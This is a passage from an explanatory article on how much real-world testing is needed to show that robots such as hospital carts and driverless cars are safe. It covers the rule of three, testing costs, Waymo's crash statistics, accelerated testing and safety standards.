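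Splitting the blame evenly may not help an engineer much either, because the cheapest fix at the junction might be a traffic rule for the whole fleet that leaves both carts' software unchanged.

### Ten thousand combinations

Teams also multiply the number of situations to test. Suppose a hospital wants to try each cart in 10 conditions, such as normal operation, a low battery, a dirty camera, a heavy load and a slow radio link. One cart needs 10 tests. Four carts can be in

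$$10^4 = 10{,}000$$

different combinations of conditions, and a fifth cart would raise that to 100,000. If the four carts are identical and their positions don't matter, many of these are duplicates and only 715 distinct combinations remain. In a corridor, positions usually do matter, because a cart with a dirty camera is more dangerous at the front of a queue than at the back.

Software testers often deal with this problem by covering only pairs, so that every condition of each robot occurs at least once with every condition of each other robot. Four carts form six pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of conditions, which makes 600 in total. A single run with all four carts covers six of these, so at least 100 runs are needed, and the runs can be arranged so that 100 are enough.

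| Number of carts whose conditions must coincide to cause the failure | Possible combinations | Share covered by the 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | 600 | 100% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% |

This is very efficient if most failures involve one or two robots. It would catch a failure in which one cart stops in the lift doorway with a low battery and another doesn't receive the warning because its radio link is slow. It would probably miss a jam that also needs a third cart with a dirty camera to close in from behind. It also doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to list, such as a power cut across a third of the city.

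Covering a pair of conditions means trying it at least once, but one try may not be enough. If a pair causes a collision one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. Runs are quick to repeat in simulation, where Kadian and colleagues computed the results for all nine of their models in under a minute. Each run on their physical robot took about six minutes. At that speed, 100 runs would take 10 hours, and trying all 10,000 combinations once would take 1,000 hours.

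## What real-world testing costs

Even 1,000 hours of testing a robot team would cover each combination of conditions only once. To show that a failure is rare, testers need many runs without it, and the rarer it has to be, the more runs they need.

### The rule of three

Suppose a cart has a chance p of hitting somebody on each journey, and the journeys are independent. Its chance of completing n journeys without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that p is below some limit need enough journeys that a cart exactly at the limit would get through them all only 5% of the time:

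$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 journeys without a collision, testers can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 collision-free journeys. These figures come from an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three, which works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

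Most physical trials in robotics papers are far smaller. The tray-packing arm had five trials for each type of tray. Five flawless trials would rule out only failure rates above 45%, using the exact formula needed for so few trials. He and colleagues ran each of their navigation models 60 times. Sixty flawless runs would rule out failure rates above about 5%.

The 3 in the formula applies only if there are no failures. It rises to about 4.7 after one failure and about 6.3 after two, so a single collision raises the number of journeys needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit from 3,000 to about 4,700. The journeys also have to resemble the ones the cart will make in service, because 3,000 trips down the same empty corridor provide very little evidence about how safe the cart is in a busy one.

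### Fifty hours or two thousand

Arms, carts and teams all need 3,000 clean runs to reach the 1-in-1,000 limit, but the runs take different amounts of time. The run lengths in this table are assumptions.

| Test | Length of a run | Time on the clock | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm moving an object | 1 minute | 50 hours | 50 |
| One cart making a journey | 10 minutes | 500 hours | 500 |
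| Four carts working together | 10 minutes | 500 hours | 2,000 |

Kadian and colleagues' small wheeled robot took six minutes per run. At that pace, testing the cart would take 300 hours and testing the team would take 1,200 robot-hours. The small robot's courses were in a single laboratory room, so a trip across a hospital would probably take longer.

Part of the tenfold difference between the arm and the cart comes from counting failures per run. One failure in 1,000 runs means one every 17 hours for the arm but one every 167 hours for the cart, so the cart has to meet a stricter hourly standard. If the standard for both were fewer than one failure per 100 hours, each would need 300 hours of testing without a failure. A hospital that cares about injuries per year should compare them by the hour, and by that measure navigation looks no slower to test than manipulation.

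The extra time needed to test teams is harder to remove. Four carts tested separately could finish 3,000 journeys in 125 hours by driving at the same time in different corridors, but a team test needs all four in the same run.

### Staff, space and resets

Hardware prices explain little of the difference in testing costs, because arms and small mobile robots both range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, though four robots cost about four times as much as one. Staff time makes a bigger difference, because somebody has to watch the robot, stop it in an emergency and put everything back for the next run.

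The next table shows how these costs could add up for 3,000 runs. It assumes that one person can watch three fenced-off arms, that one person walks beside each moving cart, and that the team also needs a coordinator. Staff cost $40 an hour.

| | One arm | One cart | Four carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reset after each run | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total time, including resets | 75 hours | 600 hours | 750 hours |
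| Staff per test | One-third of a person | 1 person | 5 people |
| Staff hours | 25 | 600 | 3,750 |
| Staff cost | $1,000 | $24,000 | $150,000 |

On these assumptions, testing the team costs 150 times as much as testing the arm, mostly because of supervision. Different assumptions would change the ratio greatly. For example, a cart can often begin its next journey where the last one ended, which removes most of the resetting. Cleaning up after an arm spills a liquid may take a long time.

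Space is another constraint. A robot arm can be tested on a bench, but a cart needs corridors, doors and a lift, which a hospital uses all day. If the hospital could spare a corridor for six hours a night, the 600 hours of testing would take 100 nights and would miss the daytime crowds that make the corridor difficult to navigate.

### Sharing robots

Research groups can reduce these costs by sharing robots and staff. In RoboArena, laboratories at several universities test models on the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two models without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The organisers combine the comparisons into a ranking. No group has to pay for all of the testing, and the testing covers a wider range of rooms and objects than one laboratory could provide.

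Navigation has similar schemes. Teams entering the BARN Challenge submit software for a standard wheeled robot. The organisers test it in simulation, and the best teams then run it through physical obstacle courses at a robotics conference. Entrants to the Earth Rover Challenge use the internet to control small pavement robots in several cities, so a group can test its software on streets in another country without shipping a robot there.

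The Robotarium at the Georgia Institute of Technology lets outside researchers test programs on a team of small wheeled robots. They upload a program and receive the recorded results. The robots recharge themselves, so they need little attention between experiments, and a barrier-function filter protects them from mistakes in the uploaded programs.

That protection makes the Robotarium affordable, but it also hides the failures a safety researcher wants to count, because a program that would have crashed the robots produces a recording without a crash. Researchers could count how often the filter changed a command, but this would measure near misses with other small robots, not danger to people.

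The other schemes have a similar gap. RoboArena's comparisons show which model people prefer, but not how often either one does harm, and the BARN courses use stationary obstacles. Sharing also doesn't reduce the number of runs that the rule of three requires, which for rare injuries is far more than any of these facilities could do.

### Two hundred and seventy-five million miles

Driverless cars are the navigating robots with the most evidence behind them, and the researchers who worked out how much they would need used the same arithmetic. According to RAND, an American research organisation, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. If nobody dies along the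 way, the rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

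Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the mileage the formula requires for deaths if none occur. But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in roughly their first 127 million miles, though Waymo directly caused neither. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the company would need about 580 million miles in total, with no further deaths.

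Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's rate of two deaths in 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one in about 80 million. But two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo's true rate is worse than average. The 95% range for that rate runs from one death per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so it could be several times worse or several times better.

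The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. If a human driver hits a Waymo and someone dies, Raifman's calculation divides that death by Waymo's miles alone, whereas the national figure divides a death in a crash between two human drivers by the miles of both cars.

Philip Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison with human drivers on deaths would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo reported in 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would reach 2 billion in about eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman had earlier estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor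 de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### Waymo's crash record

The evidence is much better for crashes that are more common than fatal ones. This table gives Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, in crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
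| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |

The company also counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. Rear-end injury crashes fell the least, by 48%.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used largely the same method at 56.7 million miles. It has four main steps:

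1. Count the crashes that Waymo has to report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault.
2. Calculate the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, leaving out motorways.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes.
4. Raise the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.

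The fourth step makes Waymo look slightly better. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The figure for serious crashes is less secure because it depends on about three events. Waymo's earlier figures, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also imply about three, so another 100 million miles seem to have added none. That may be a real success, but Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms it, so some recent serious crashes could be missing.

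Small numbers of crashes have also led to the opposite conclusion. A Hunter College report, covered by Gothamist, concluded that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York City's ride-hail and taxi fleet. Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a single crash made up a third of the evidence. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit the line of cars, killing someone in another car. The Hunter College researchers also warned of discrepancies in the city's data.

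### What independent researchers make of it

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was switched off from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

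Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher, based on a small sample. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, although the researchers used a different method. They had to judge which crashes to count, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

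Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo partly accounts for this by leaving motorways out of the human figures used for comparison, but the results still can't show how its cars perform on faster roads.

Koopman notes that Waymo drives around half of its California miles with no passengers. He expects a robotaxi to do about a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi only because it carries fewer people. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is empty. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

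Human help is harder to account for. Missy Cummings argues that a company can't show its cars are safe without disclosing how much its remote staff intervene. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry practice, but that finding doesn't show how many crashes the staff prevented. This matters a lot to anyone using the cars' record as evidence about the software, though it may not matter to passengers, who get the cars and staff as one service.

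Software updates raise a similar problem. Koopman suggests that companies restart the count after each major update, since the new version might behave differently. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have fewer than three injury crashes a week, compared with about 15 for human drivers over the same distance, so a large increase after an update would show within weeks. For deaths, Waymo would need about 16 months without an update or a death just to reach 275 million miles.

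Crash rates also leave out harm without a crash, such as the ambulance that a stalled car delayed during San Francisco's power cut.

### Who can afford this much evidence

Despite these objections, Waymo's record is good evidence that a navigating robot can be safer than the human drivers it replaces, at least on slower city streets and when safety is measured by injuries. It also suggests that a company can test navigation at scale, since Waymo has far more physical test data than any published study of a robot arm.

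Few other organizations could repeat Waymo's real-world testing. Its fleet has about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae. Assuming each cost $100,000, the fleet would have cost $400 million, not counting depots, staff and remote assistance. Fares pay for some of the driving, but a laboratory with a prototype has no such income. The project began inside Google in 2009 and didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020.

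Other robotaxi companies have collected mileage too, and disclosing it would cost very little. However, IIHS notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Researchers therefore can't calculate crash rates for its competitors.

Hospitals face the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that carts injure somebody on fewer than 1 in 100,000 journeys, hospitals would need 300,000 journeys without an injury, about nine times the number of transport requests in Siwek and Świetlicka's data. A group of hospitals could collect that many in ordinary service if they all recorded journeys and injuries the same way. But they would have the evidence only after patients had been exposed to the risk.

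### Testing the dangerous moments more often

Most journeys are uneventful, so most test time teaches very little. Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in ordinary service and then corrects for this in the calculation. Statisticians call the correction importance sampling:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here n is the number of test runs, and f is 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. P is how often that run's situation, x, occurs in ordinary service, and Q is how often it occurs in the test.

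For example, suppose a patient steps out in front of a cart on 1 journey in 1,000, and the cart hits the patient in 2% of those cases. Ordinary driving would produce one collision in 50,000 journeys. Testers instead make somebody step out in half of 1,000 runs. They see about 10 collisions, and each one counts for 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.00002$$

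or 1 in 50,000, which is correct. The testers have measured a very rare event with only 1,000 runs. With 10 collisions, the estimate could still easily be off by a factor of nearly two.

The method depends on knowing how often the danger arises. If patients actually step out on 1 journey in 200, the true risk is five times the estimate. The method also depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If the cart has a rare fault that makes it swerve in an empty corridor, the test will probably miss it. Even if there are no collisions in the other 500 runs, in which nobody steps out, the rule of three only shows that the collision rate on such journeys is below 0.6%, a limit 300 times the risk the testers calculated.

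In 2023, Shuo Feng, Liu and colleagues published a well-known version for cars, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to behave dangerously at the moments most likely to expose a weakness. They made this training practical by removing uneventful stretches of driving from the data. They also drove a physical car on a test track while feeding its software simulated traffic, so a dangerous encounter couldn't damage a second car or hurt its driver.

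In a related approach, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal collisions between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of one of the vehicles. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid many of the crashes people have, but the method can't reveal crashes that only a robot would cause, because the records include only human crashes.

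A 2023 disaster in San Francisco was of that kind. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The car then dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb, as Zipper recounts. Testers could have staged this safely with a dummy, but only if someone had thought of the scenario first.

### Limits on putting people in danger

In the test above, the cart would have hit 10 people if the testers had used volunteers. No ethics committee should approve a test like that. Testers can instead use padded dummies, run the cart slowly, or tell volunteers what will happen and let them stop at any time.

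Each substitute makes the test less realistic. A dummy doesn't jump back or freeze. A slow cart gives its software more time to react. Volunteers who know that a cart is coming are more careful than a patient who has just had bad news. Researchers should also be slowest to recruit the people most at risk, such as frail patients and small children.

Simulated pedestrians can help, as simulated traffic did for the car on the test track. A physical cart can brake for a patient who exists only in its software, which tests its planning and brakes at full speed. But this doesn't test the camera, so it wouldn't reveal a failure to recognise a patient in a wheelchair in dim light.

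Robot arms are easier to test for safety. Testers can press an arm against a force sensor that stands in for a human hand and compare the reading with a published limit. A sensor can't replace the nurse in the freezing robot problem, because the danger depends on what she decides to do.

### What the standards require

If testing can't show that serious accidents are rare enough, engineers need another way to justify putting a robot near people. Existing safety standards rely mostly on analysis. According to the survey by Feng and colleagues, engineers in the functional-safety tradition follow standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, and refer to the required levels of reliability as "safety integrity levels".

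IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety levels. For a function that works continuously, the second-lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running nonstop. Engineers therefore calculate the failure rate from the records of individual parts and add backups to lower it. Two stop circuits that each fail once in 1,000 uses would both fail about once in a million uses, as long as nothing disables them together.

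This approach doesn't transfer well to a learned model, because errors such as mistaking a patient for a doorway have no catalogued failure rates. One option is to leave the model out of the safety calculation and use a simpler device, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes, to stop the robot. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance rather than requirements.

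The main standards for robots near people differ in what they ask for:

| Machine | Standard | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | ISO 10218 | Assess the hazards of the robot and its workplace, then use guards, emergency stops and reliable controls |
| Arms sharing space with people | ISO/TS 15066 | Limit force, pressure and energy when the arm touches a person |
| Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses | ISO 3691-4 | Detect people in the truck's path and stop, control its speed, and prepare the area where it drives |
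| Personal care robots | ISO 13482 | Assess the hazards, remove them by design where possible, then add protection and warnings |

The most precise tests for contact with people are those for robot arms. A manufacturer can measure how hard an arm presses and check whether the force is within the limit. For trucks, a tester can place a leg-sized cylinder in the vehicle's path and check that the truck stops. Both tests are cheap and repeatable, and can be done without injuring anyone.

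A hospital cart doesn't fit this scheme well. The truck standard is designed for workplaces where the operator can mark routes and train the staff, but patients and visitors get no training. The standard for personal care robots suits contact with the public better, but it covers very different machines, so a lot depends on the manufacturer's own hazard assessment.

Developers of driverless cars use a broader method called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it makes this argument before releasing each version, then checks it against crash statistics. A hospital could ask a cart supplier for a safety case that covers the hospital's lifts, its night staffing and what happens if every cart loses its connection at once.
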